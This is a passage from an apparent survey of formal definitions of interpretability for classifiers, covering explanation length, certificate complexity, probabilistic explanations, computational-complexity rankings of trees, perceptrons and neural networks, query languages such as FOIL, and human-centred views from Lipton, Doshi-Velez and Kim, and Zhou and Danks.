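- **X also holds the centre.** The AXp still guarantees a predicted win. The path does not settle the matter, and a reader who thinks the empty centre was part of the reason may wrongly answer that the prediction changes.
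- **X loses the top right square.** Neither explanation settles this, because a sufficient reason does not rule out other reasons. A reader of the AXp may be more tempted to assume that the prediction must change.
- **X holds only the bottom right square. Would adding the centre matter?** It would, because the tree then predicts a win. A reader of the AXp may wrongly conclude that the tree ignores the centre, whereas the path shows that the tree tests it.

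The third question matters because an experiment with only the first question would favour the AXp from the start. Researchers should record accuracy and time separately, and ask people which explanation they prefer and which they find more convincing. They should also repeat the test with deep trees, with the explanation out of sight, and with realistic features that people have expectations about, such as income and past defaults.

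The test would need far more people than the 15 in Saribatur and colleagues' removal group. If each person answered one question, it would need about 290 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. If people who read paths thought that the centre would spoil the win more often than people who read shorter explanations, critics of path explanations would have the evidence about readers that they now lack. If path readers were equally accurate and only a second or two slower, superfluous conditions in small trees would be little cause for worry.

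## Defining interpretability by the length of explanations

The experiments on readers do not show how long an explanation can get before people stop understanding it. One can still define interpretability by the length of explanations and leave the exact limit open. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, give the strictest definition of this kind. They call a classifier *k-AXp-interpretable* if

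for every input v in F, the prediction for v has an AXp with at most k features.

A family of models, such as all decision trees of depth four, is interpretable if the same limit k on explanation length holds for every member. The definition requires only that a short explanation exists. Cooper and colleagues treat whether anyone can find it efficiently as a separate question, which they call explainability.

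### Short answers to "why?" and "why not?"

The definition mentions only AXps because limiting their length also limits how many features must change to get a different prediction. If every prediction has an AXp with at most k features, then an approved applicant has at most k feature values that together guarantee approval. A refused applicant given those same values would also be approved, so changing at most k features is enough to reverse the refusal. The same reasoning applies to other predictions, so every prediction also has a CXp with at most k features.

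The reverse does not hold, because every CXp can be short while every AXp is long. The parity function is an example. Suppose a lamp has a switch at each of ten doors and is on when an even number of switches are up. Flipping any one switch turns the lamp on or off, so every CXp has one feature. But the positions of nine switches don't determine whether the lamp is on, so the only AXp contains all ten.

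### Few features per reason, few reasons

For yes-or-no features, a classifier is k-AXp-interpretable exactly when we can write both of its classes as DNF formulas with at most k literals in each conjunction. If every approval has an AXp of at most k features, joining those AXps with OR gives such a formula for approval, and the same works for refusal. Conversely, given two such formulas, every input satisfies a conjunction in one of them. That conjunction guarantees the prediction, so it contains an AXp of at most k features.

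Under the original loan policy, every approval or refusal can be explained with at most two conditions, so the policy is 2-AXp-interpretable. However, any decision tree for the policy must be at least three tests deep.

Theoretical computer scientists call the smallest k that works for a function its *certificate complexity*. A certificate is a set of feature values that determines the output. Cooper and colleagues note that theorists have studied this measure extensively but know little about the structure of functions for which it is small.

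The main theorem is that such functions also have few reasons. A k-AXp-interpretable classifier has a DNF formula with at most k^k conjunctions for each class, however many features the data contain. For example, suppose a lender makes nine checks in three groups of three, and approves an applicant who passes every check in at least one group. There are three reasons for approval, each with three conditions. A refusal requires one failed check from each group, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 reasons, also with three conditions each.

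Every reason for refusal must contradict every reason for approval, because otherwise an applicant could satisfy both. This lets us count the refusals:

1. Take the approval reason "passed checks 1, 2 and 3". Each of the 27 refusal reasons includes a failure on one of these checks, so at least a third of them must share the same failure. Nine include a failure on check 1.
2. Take an approval reason that a failure on check 1 does not rule out, such as "passed checks 4, 5 and 6". At least a third of the nine must share a failure here too. Three include a failure on check 4.
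3. Do the same with checks 7, 8 and 9. One refusal reason is left.

In general, each step keeps at least 1/k of the reasons. After at most k steps, the shared conditions form a complete reason, and only one irreducible reason can contain them all. So there were at most k^k reasons at the start. The nine-check lender has exactly k^k reasons, so the bound is tight.

The bound is 4 for k = 2 and 27 for k = 3, but 823,543 for k = 7. A model whose explanations all stay within Miller's seven items could therefore need 823,543 different reasons for one of its classes. Each person in that class would get a short explanation, but the full list of reasons would be too long for anyone to read.

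### Short explanations without shallow trees

A decision tree of depth k is always k-AXp-interpretable, because each path has at most k conditions. Some functions have short explanations but need deep trees. Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes at least three of five checks. Any three passes guarantee approval and any three failures guarantee refusal, so k is 3. But if an applicant passes two of the first four checks in a tree and fails the other two, the tree must also test the fifth. In general, a majority vote among 2k − 1 features has AXps of k features and needs a tree of depth 2k − 1.

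Cooper and colleagues looked for a kind of model that includes more of these functions and that a program can learn from data. They call it a *nested k-DNF*. It starts from a grid of literals with k rows and k columns. Each conjunction takes some literals from the left end of each row, up to k in total, and cannot skip any. For k = 2, a lender might use this grid:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
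| Row 1 | steady income | no past default |
| Row 2 | guarantor | savings |

The lender could then have three rules:

- IF steady income AND no past default THEN **approve**
- IF steady income AND guarantor THEN **approve**
- IF guarantor AND savings THEN **approve**
- Otherwise **refuse**

Any approval has a reason with two conditions. A reason for a refusal consists of the first condition in each row that the applicant fails. An applicant with a steady income, a past default, savings and no guarantor fails "no past default" in row 1 and "guarantor" in row 2. The default blocks the first rule and the missing guarantor blocks the other two, so these two facts guarantee the refusal. The first failures always guarantee a refusal because a rule that uses a later condition in a row also uses every earlier one. The explanation needs at most one feature per row, so at most k in total. A tree of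 depth two can't express this policy, because it can test at most three different features.

Nested formulas can use at most k² features, while a tree of depth k can use up to 2^k − 1. For k of 3 or more, nested formulas also can't express the majority vote. Cooper and colleagues prove that nested formulas can express more functions than trees of depth k if k is at least 4 and the number of features lies between k² and 2^(2^(k−1)/k − 1). That range is empty for k = 4, 5 and 6, so the result first applies at k = 7, with between 49 and 282 features.

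### How nested formulas compared with trees

Cooper and colleagues trained nested formulas with a simple heuristic on eleven public datasets and compared them with CART trees of depth k. Because a nested formula describes only one class, they trained one version for each class. These are the average test accuracies across the datasets:

| k | Trees | Formulas for class 1 | Formulas for class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
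| 2 | 80.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| 6 | 87.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |

Their conclusion that the two kinds of model are comparable holds for small k, but at k = 6 the trees were three to four points more accurate. On the tic-tac-toe data, the trees reached 92.3 per cent and the better version of the formulas reached 79.4. On the diabetes data, the formulas for class 1 reached 79.6 per cent and the trees 77.4. The formulas' accuracy also varied between training runs, which Cooper and colleagues take as a sign that a better search would improve it. Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault have since used a SAT solver for the search in *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs* (2026), and they report nested formulas as accurate as random forests.

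In the 2025 experiment, Cooper and colleagues compared the number of rules in a formula with the number of leaves in a tree. At k = 6, the tic-tac-toe formulas had 15 rules on average and the trees had 33.8 leaves. This comparison favours the formulas, because their rules describe one class and the leaves describe both. The experiment did not measure the length of explanations. Both kinds of model guarantee an AXp of at most k features, but their typical AXps may be shorter.

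### Testing the definition

According to Cooper and colleagues, trees of limited depth are the only commonly used models that meet their definition. Linear models, random forests, decision lists and neural networks may all need explanations that grow in proportion to the number of features. The rule "yes if any of m features is present" shows this for linear models and lists. A linear model can count the features present and answer yes if the total is at least one, and a list needs one short rule per feature. When every feature is absent, the answer "no" depends on all m of them, so the only AXp has m features.

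Yet anyone can read that rule and explain the answer in a few words: none of the features is present. An AXp has to list each feature separately, so with a hundred features the rule has k = 100, even though every input except this one has an AXp with a single feature. The definition uses the worst case, however rare it is. In a screening test for a hundred symptoms, though, having none may be the most common result, and verifying it would require checking all hundred. The number k measures the work of confirming a single prediction, which can be large even when the rule is easy to understand.

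The contrast between trees and the other models also depends on limiting the size of the trees but not of the others. A model that uses at most m features can't have an AXp with more than m features. The CORELS list for predicting arrests uses only age, sex and prior offences, so none of its AXps has more than three features. A family of linear models that each use at most five features is also interpretable, with k = 5. If the features are yes-or-no, every interpretable family has such a limit, because at most k^k conjunctions of at most k literals can mention only k^(k+1) features. For such features, a family of trees, lists or neural networks therefore meets the definition exactly when there is a fixed limit on the number of features each member uses.

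Some models that nobody would call readable therefore meet this definition. A neural network with seven yes-or-no inputs is 7-AXp-interpretable, even if its owner keeps it secret. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) points out that interpretability also restricts how one writes a classifier, which this definition leaves out. The nine-check lender could publish its policy as three rules for approval or as 27 rules for refusal. Both versions have k = 3, but most people would much rather read the three rules.

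### Allowing exceptions

A strict guarantee may need many conditions just to exclude a few unusual inputs. Researchers have therefore proposed *probabilistic explanations*, which accept a set of features S if

P(κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ,

where δ is a chosen threshold such as 95 per cent. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give the example of a loan approval whose strict explanation needs six conditions: the age of the account, citizenship, income, debt, credit history and time in work. Income and debt alone might guarantee approval for 98 per cent of the applicants who match on those two. The shorter explanation is easier to take in, but another applicant who meets both conditions can't be sure of a loan.

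How much shorter the explanations become depends on the model. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* gives average lengths for predictions whose AXps had more than seven features:

| Data | δ = 100% | δ = 95% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 10.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Chess endgames | 9.0 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Census incomes | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Printed letters | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

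These figures assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely. Allowing exceptions then doesn't help with the rule "yes if any of a hundred features is present". When all the features are absent, leaving even one out of the explanation reduces the probability of "no" to 50 per cent.

Koriche and colleagues use a distribution that can make inputs similar to the case more likely. The probability of an input is proportional to e^(−σd), where d is the number of features on which it differs from the case, and the user chooses σ. At σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely. At σ = 6.91, each feature differs slightly less than one time in a thousand. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the explanation for the all-absent input then has to fix 49 features. With a threshold of 90 per cent it fixes none, because the answer is "no" more than 90 per cent of the time anyway, and an explanation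 with no features is useless to a person who asks why. The explanation for the same prediction can have 100 features, 49 or none, depending on the σ and threshold that someone chooses.

Exceptions also change what it means for an explanation to contain nothing superfluous. If a set is sufficient, adding a feature keeps it sufficient, but adding a feature can lower a probability. An example in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* amounts to a model that predicts 1 unless exactly two of three features are present. Take the input with all three present:

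| Features fixed | Share of matching inputs with prediction 1 |
|---|---|
| All three | 100% |
| Any two | 50% |
| Any one | 50% |
| None | 62.5% |

With a threshold of 60 per cent, we can't drop any single feature from the full set, but we can drop all three together. So removing features one at a time no longer guarantees an irreducible explanation. Unless P = NP, no fast method is guaranteed to find one, even for trees. But in the experiments on trees, removing features one at a time found an irreducible explanation at least 96 per cent of the time. The argument for the k^k bound also fails, because a reason for approval doesn't have to contradict a reason for refusal if both allow exceptions.

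Koriche and colleagues extend the idea to explanations that give weights to a few features. In their example, a lender offers a borrower an interest rate of 8 per cent. A low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11. A list of the two features would not show that one lowered the rate and the other raised it. They also show that the error of such an explanation on similar cases is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the error of the weighted sum in approximating the model, where k is the number of features. For seven features, the factor is 128 if all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0), which is seldom a useful guarantee. At σ = 3, it falls to about 1.4.

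### Adding accuracy and stability to the score

An earlier proposal measures the length of the whole model and combines it with two other qualities. Margot (2020), in *A rigorous method to compare interpretability*, scores methods that learn trees or rules by

α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity,

where the three weights add up to 1. Predictivity is the share by which the model reduces the error of always making the same prediction. For stability, one trains the method on two separate halves of the data and calculates the share of rules that the two models have in common. Simplicity compares the total number of conditions with that of the simplest model in the comparison, which scores 1. A model with twice as many conditions scores 0.5.

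Unlike k, this score depends on the data and on the other methods being compared. Adding a very simple method lowers the simplicity of all the others. The score also makes accuracy part of interpretability, whereas Rudin and colleagues keep the two separate to show how much of one is traded for the other.

The choice of weights can change which method scores highest. Margot derived the weights from how the scores varied across the experiments, not from any test of readers. For classification, they were 0.88 for predictivity, 0.09 for stability and 0.03 for simplicity. On data about forest cover, a rule learner called PART got the highest interpretability score, 0.75, against 0.71 for CART, although PART's models had roughly a hundred times as many conditions. With equal weights, CART would have scored 0.89 and PART 0.58. Margot names a third method, RIPPER, as the most interpretable of the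 three, but it doesn't have the highest score on any of the four classification datasets.

A small change in the data can give people different reasons for the same decision. Stability addresses this problem, which k does not measure. But Margot compares rules as they are written. Although the two scholarship trees make identical predictions, they test residence and the exam in opposite orders and share only one of their three rules, so their stability would be one third.

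Margot also concedes that a hundred rules with one condition each count as no less simple than one rule with a hundred conditions. The limit on the length of AXps doesn't always separate them either. If any one of the hundred rules is enough for approval, explaining a refusal may take all hundred features. Explaining an approval under the single long rule also takes all hundred, so both policies have k = 100.

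## Defining interpretability by the cost of answering questions about a model

Cooper and colleagues ask only whether a short explanation exists, not how long it takes to find one. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues instead define one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions more easily. They wanted to know whether the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks has a counterpart in the theory of computation.

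Their definition compares two classes of models, C₁ and C₂, on a fixed question Q. C₁ is strictly more interpretable than C₂ with respect to Q if

answering Q for C₁ is in complexity class K₁, answering Q for C₂ is hard for complexity class K₂, and K₁ is strictly contained in K₂.

For example, K₁ may be P, the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and K₂ may be NP. Nobody has proved that the two differ, so the comparisons assume that P ≠ NP or something similar. The comparisons also apply to whole classes of models, such as all decision trees of any size, not to one particular tree.

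### Three questions about a prediction

Barceló and colleagues chose three main questions for models with yes-or-no features and two classes. The original loan policy, which approves anyone with a guarantor or with a steady income and no past default, can illustrate them:

- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter the prediction? For an applicant with no past default, a steady income and a guarantor, the answer is two.
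- What is the smallest number of features that guarantees the prediction? For the same applicant the answer is one, the guarantor.
- If only some features are known, how many of the possible ways to fill in the rest lead to approval? If the lender knows only that an applicant has no past default, the answer is three out of four.

They compared three kinds of model: decision trees and more general diagrams in which branches may rejoin; perceptrons, which are linear models with a threshold; and multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary neural networks. They also asked how hard it is to check whether a given set of features is sufficient.

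| Question | Trees and diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient set | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. Theorists expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to remain hard even for a program that could solve any NP problem instantly.

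Every question in the table is easier to answer about trees than about multilayer networks, and every question except counting is also easier to answer about perceptrons. To that extent, the results support the common belief.

### How the ranking changes with the question

Neither trees nor perceptrons are more interpretable on every question. We can write the loan policy as a perceptron that gives 3 points for a guarantor, 1 for a steady income and −2 for a past default, and approves if the total is above 0. The well-qualified applicant has 4 points. Losing the guarantor would lower her total by 3, a default by 2 and losing her income by 1, whatever her other features are. A program can therefore find the smallest sufficient set by fixing the features with the largest effects first. With the guarantor fixed, the lowest possible total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the guarantor alone is enough for approval.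 Changing features in the same order finds the smallest change that reverses the decision. In a tree, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no such order.

Counting the inputs that a model approves is easier for a tree than for a perceptron, because every input ends at exactly one leaf and the counts for the approving leaves can be added. Among applicants with no past default, the leaf for a steady income covers two possible applicants and the leaf for a guarantor without an income covers one, so there are three approvals. The inputs that a perceptron approves don't fall into a small number of separate groups. Counting them amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-complete.

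This difficulty depends on precise weights, however. If fifty features are each worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10, there are about a quadrillion inputs but at most 501 different totals. A program can therefore count by adding the features one by one and recording the number of ways to reach each total. Even with precise weights, a program can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. So although the theorem ranks trees above perceptrons for counting, it gives little reason to prefer a tree to a scorecard with small whole-number points.

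Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen questions. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) instead recorded which of nine questions a program can answer in polynomial time for each kind of model. Some of the questions check whether a model behaves as expected, such as whether a higher income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. A program can answer all nine questions in polynomial time for decision trees, but none of them for decision lists, DNF formulas, random forests or neural networks.

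This gives each kind of model a single score, but the score depends on which questions are on the list. If the list included finding the smallest sufficient set, decision trees would no longer get a perfect score. The score also puts a decision list of three short rules in the same category as a neural network, because it is based on the worst case among decision lists of any length.

### One irreducible explanation and the smallest one

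For a tree, finding an irreducible sufficient set takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The proof of hardness suggests why the two tasks differ. Barceló and colleagues show that a tree can encode a problem much like placing as few fire stations as possible in a city so that every district has a station in it or next door.

Suppose every district in a city must have a station or border a district that has one. The city has a central district and ten outer ones, and each outer district borders only the centre. If only the outer districts have stations, the city can't close any of them, because the district that lost its station would have none next door. This ten-station plan is irreducible, yet a single station in the centre would serve the whole city. Closing stations one at a time can't turn the first plan into the second, because the second needs a new station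 in the centre.

Dropping features one at a time has the same limitation, so the irreducible set it finds may be much larger than the smallest one. A program may have to compare very many combinations of features to be sure of finding the smallest set.

Solvers can still help with the search, which Izza and colleagues translate into a MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy some constraints and then satisfies as many others as it can. Here, the explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Subject to that requirement, the solver leaves out as many features as possible. It can also list the explanations in order of size.

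### Which limits make explanation tractable

NP-hardness doesn't say what makes a problem hard. *Parameterized complexity* studies whether the difficulty comes from one quantity that may be small in practice. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a quantity k if a program can solve it in time

f(k) × nᶜ,

where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and f can be any computable function, even one that grows very fast. The time may explode as k grows, but for a fixed k it grows only moderately with the size of the model.

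Barceló and colleagues used this theory to compare shallow and deep neural networks because the ordinary complexity classes don't separate them. Under a standard kind of assumption, and for networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is easier with 6 layers than with 36. The result doesn't establish whether it is easier with 6 layers than with 7.

Ordyniak and colleagues applied the theory to decision trees, sets and lists. For trees, finding the smallest sufficient set of features can take too long even when that set is small. A program can try every set of k features, but with 50 features there are about 2.1 million sets of five and 10 billion sets of ten. The problem is not fixed-parameter tractable for k unless a widely held conjecture is false.

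Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a tree's decision is tractable if one of the two classes has few leaves. Suppose a large tree for loan decisions has only ten leaves for refusal, and an applicant is approved. Each of her features rules out some of the ten paths to refusal. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of these paths, so a program can record the smallest set of features that rules out each combination. Ordyniak and colleagues do not study depth separately, but a limit on depth also limits the number of leaves. A tree of yes-or-no tests that is at most four tests deep has at most 16 leaves, so one of the classes has at most eight.

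For both sets and lists, AXps become tractable when there are few rules, but not when the rules are merely short. Short rules do help answer the question "what is the least I would have to change?" Ordyniak and colleagues give a method that takes each rule for another class in turn and makes the changes needed to satisfy its condition. If an earlier rule now fires, the method tries breaking each of that rule's conditions in turn. With at most three conditions per rule and at most four changes in total, it tries at most 3⁴ = 81 sequences of choices for each rule it starts from. The method is therefore practical even for a list with many rules, if a small change is enough.

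They also studied forests, in which several trees vote on the output. A program can combine the trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then repeating this with each remaining tree. Three trees with 20 leaves each become a single tree with at most 8,000 leaves, but ten such trees could need about 10 trillion. If the number of trees is unlimited, explanations remain hard to find even when each tree is tiny.

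These results are more useful to a developer than a ranking of model classes, because they show which parts of a model to keep small. A developer who expects applicants to ask why the model refused them should limit the number of rules in a decision list as well as the length of each rule.

### Additive models and the values a feature can take

The amount of computation needed to explain a model's output can also depend on how finely its features are measured. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies generalized additive models, which convert each feature into a number through its own curve and add up the results. Practitioners commonly consider these models interpretable because they can plot each curve and see what the feature contributes.

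To find the smallest sufficient set, a program can compute the lowest and highest values of each curve, then fix the most important features first, as with a perceptron. If each feature has only a small fixed number of possible values, the program can find these limits by trying them all, whatever produced the curve. For continuous features, it can still calculate the limits quickly if the curves are splines, which are made of simple polynomial pieces. If a neural network or a collection of boosted trees produces each curve, finding the limits is hard, and so is finding the smallest sufficient set. Rounding a continuous feature such as age into a few bands can therefore make the smallest sufficient set easy to find.

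Counting completions is #P-complete for every additive classifier in the study. Checking whether a feature can ever affect the prediction is easy for splines with continuous inputs but coNP-complete when the inputs are discrete. With discrete inputs, a feature can add points without ever changing a decision, as when approval requires ten points, this feature is worth one, and every other feature is worth a multiple of ten. Detecting such cases can require searching through combinations of the other features.

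A person can usually point to the lowest part of a plotted curve at once. In the theory, this task is hard when a neural network produces the curve, because a network can create a vast number of dips too narrow to see on the plot. A plot may therefore be enough for a person to understand the model's usual behaviour but not for a guarantee.

### Explaining one prediction or the model on average

Dropping features one at a time works if adding a feature can never make an explanation worse. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies when this is true by putting many kinds of explanation into a common form. Each kind assigns a score v(S) to a set of features S, and the task is to find a small set that scores at least δ. For a strict guarantee, δ is 1.

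The score for a single prediction is the probability used to define probabilistic explanations in the previous section. This probability can fall when we add a feature to S, but Bassan and colleagues prove that its average over all inputs can't. The average measures how often two random inputs that agree on the features in S get the same prediction.

The previous section's model that predicts 1 unless exactly two of three features are present shows the difference, again with all inputs equally likely:

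| Features in S | Score for the input with all three present | Average score over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| Any one | 50% | 56.3% |
| Any two | 50% | 62.5% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column only rises, unlike the middle column, which falls first, so a program that drops features one at a time always finds an irreducible set for the average score. For trees, the search takes polynomial time if the features are independent. If the average covers only a fixed dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, including a neural network.

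On that last question, the definition of Barceló and colleagues gives no reason to rank a tree above a neural network. But an average explanation identifies only the features that usually settle the model's decisions. That may help an auditor, but a refused applicant can't learn from it what settled her case.

### Languages for asking questions

Since the ranking depends on the question, some researchers have designed languages in which users can write their own questions. Arenas, Baez and colleagues, in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), proposed a logical language called FOIL. Its basic statements are that the model predicts positive for a complete case, and that one case fills in missing values in another. Combined with "for every" and "there exists", these can express AXps and many other questions. A user can ask whether a bank's model would ever approve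 a married applicant without children, or whether two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic could get different decisions.

Some natural questions in FOIL are hard even for trees. Suppose an application form is only partly filled in. Deciding whether it can be completed so that the lender approves it, and would still approve it after any single change, is NP-hard for trees. In a restricted part of the language, every question can be answered in polynomial time for perceptrons, but some are NP-hard for trees. In tests of easier questions on trees with up to 1,000 leaves, a prototype took 0.2 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds.

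Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, show that FOIL can't express the question of which sufficient set is smallest, even for trees. For example, a tree might approve if every feature in one group is present or every feature in another is. When all the features are present, each group is an AXp, and the smaller group is the smallest AXp. But a fixed FOIL formula can't always determine which of two large groups is smaller when they differ by one feature. FOIL can also express questions that, under standard assumptions, can't be answered with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, even for trees.

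The new language EXPLAINER lets users compare the number of features in two explanations but restricts how they combine statements. Answering any given question in EXPLAINER takes only a fixed number of solver calls, provided that a program can quickly check whether a set of features guarantees a prediction. A related language, Opt-FOIL, lets users ask for the best explanation under an order they define, and finding it takes a polynomial number of solver calls.

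Decision trees meet the condition that one can quickly check whether a set of feature values is sufficient for a prediction. Decision lists don't in general, because this check can amount to solving a satisfiability problem. The quick check also makes it easy to find an irreducible explanation of a tree's prediction, so much of the computational case for trees depends on it.

### A fast program and a human reader

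Izza and colleagues deny that paths make decision trees interpretable, but they also show that a program can compute irreducible explanations of trees quickly. On this reading, trees deserve their reputation for interpretability because a program can explain them quickly, not because people can read their paths.

Their timings support the claim about speed. For trees at most six tests deep, computing one explanation took at most 0.003 seconds on average for every dataset they list. For deeper trees, the slowest average was 0.11 seconds, for a tree with more than two thousand paths that recognises printed letters.

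One objection to this definition is that what is easy for a computer may not be easy for a person. A computer can easily find the smallest sufficient set of features for a perceptron, but hardly anyone could find it by looking at a hundred precise weights. A person can explain a list of three short rules without help, even though decision lists as a class are computationally hard to explain. An answer that is quick to compute may also be too long to use. For example, if a perceptron outputs "yes" when any of a hundred features is present, explaining a "no" means listing all hundred as absent.

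Barceló and colleagues largely accept this objection. They describe computational complexity as a formal proxy, say that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and do not claim that theirs is the right one. They also note that worst-case results may not reflect how hard models are to interpret in practice.

A reader with a suitable program arguably doesn't need to do the computation. A doctor who wants to know which symptoms were enough for a diagnosis needs a correct answer, whether or not she could have found it herself. This argument is convincing when the question is known in advance and the answer is short, but the doctor must still trust the program. Trees have an advantage here because she can check a proposed reason by following every branch it leaves open and seeing whether all the leaves give the same diagnosis. She can do this by hand on a small tree, while the same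 check is coNP-complete for multilayer networks.

The reply also weakens the case for preferring trees to lists. If a program only has to answer in reasonable time, its speed on actual models matters more than the worst case. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's solver explained every list in their experiment, even though explaining lists is NP-hard. By that standard those lists were interpretable too, although the longest were too long for anyone to hold in mind.

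## Defining interpretability by what a reader can do, and why no definition is settled

Some definitions of interpretability use the length of an explanation, or the time a program takes to find it, which can be measured without showing the model to anyone. Others are based on what a person can do with the model. These are closer to the ordinary meaning of "interpretable", but anyone who uses one has to specify the person and the task.

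### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the word had no clear meaning, and the literature convinced him that it had none. He also distinguished three ways a model can be transparent.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction. For a tree, this can mean reading the whole model or following only the path that one prediction uses, and the whole model may be vastly larger. A tree with 30 levels can contain about a billion tests, but a single prediction uses at most 30 of them. At one second per test, a person could work out a prediction in half a minute but would need about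 34 years to read the tree.

*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a test in a decision tree might pick out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features don't meet this requirement. Lipton also warns that part of a model can look clearer than it is. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

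*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, even on new data. Trees are less transparent in this sense because of the Rashomon effect, where a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree.

Lipton grants that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks human limits narrow the uncertainty to a few orders of magnitude. A large enough model of any type can exceed those limits. He concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

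Very small networks can indeed be easy to follow. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. A network can compute this with two hidden units, which hold intermediate values. The first unit counts the switches that are up. The second subtracts one from that count, but never goes below zero. The output is the first value minus twice the second:

| Switches up | First unit | Second unit | Output |
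|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 (off) |

Anyone can work through this small network in seconds, and each part has a plain meaning. But most networks in practical use are far larger. So although Lipton's comparison refutes the claim that a tree is interpretable just because it is a tree, the models that people can follow, among those accurate enough for a given task, may still be mostly trees and rules.

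### Testing with readers and tasks

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand. They concede that explanation has no formal definition, and propose experiments to find out what people understand. Researchers had mostly relied on knowing an interpretable model when they saw one. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider that a reasonable start, since humans are the right judges, but it gives no way to tell whether a short rule list is more interpretable than a sparse linear model.

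Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of test. The most convincing uses real people and the real task, such as checking whether doctors diagnose patients better with an explanation than without one. A cheaper kind gives laypeople a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. The cheapest involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a stand-in most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it.

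By that standard, the definitions in the previous two sections are stand-ins that still lack this support. The limit k on explanation length and the complexity class of a question are precise, but nobody has shown that people understand models better when either is lower. Simple counts can also mislead, since new concepts slowed readers in Lage and colleagues' study far more than extra lines did.

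Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a tree less than four tests deep helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers could then look for patterns that predict which method will suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that tasks have similar requirements when their users have similar expertise and time, and want to understand the same kind of thing, either a single decision or a general pattern. The time available may range from seconds for a nurse at a bedside to days for a scientist. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that the table would take a lot of work to fill, because every cell requires a study in a real application.

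### What different people need to understand

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility matters only so far as it helps people reach their goals, and that it is not a property of the model alone. Those goals differ between the people who build a system, those who use it and those affected by its decisions.

A refused loan applicant may be able to change her circumstances but not the lender's model. She needs to know which changes would have led to approval, and a contrastive explanation (CXp) identifies them. The loan officer needs to know what the model is for and when to distrust it, for instance that the lender trained it on personal loans, not business loans. The developer needs to know how the model computes its answer in order to repair and adapt it.

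Zhou and Danks point out that a person can know a system computes x² − y² without knowing how. One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another multiplies x + y by x − y. The difference matters to the developer but not to the applicant. Whether interpretability belongs to a model's form or its function therefore depends on the person.

They also accept that a false belief can sometimes make a system more intelligible. Suppose a loan officer believes that the lender refuses everyone with a past default. This is false, because a guarantor is enough for approval. But if no defaulter at that branch ever has a guarantor, the belief never misleads the officer. Marques-Silva would call it an incorrect explanation, because it fails at a point in feature space. His standard is safer, since the belief will mislead the officer if a defaulter with a guarantor ever applies.

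In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) challenges the idea that black boxes pose an important problem of interpretability. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretable models. For example, someone worried about discrimination can test whether a lender treats otherwise identical applicants differently without first deciding whether its model is interpretable.

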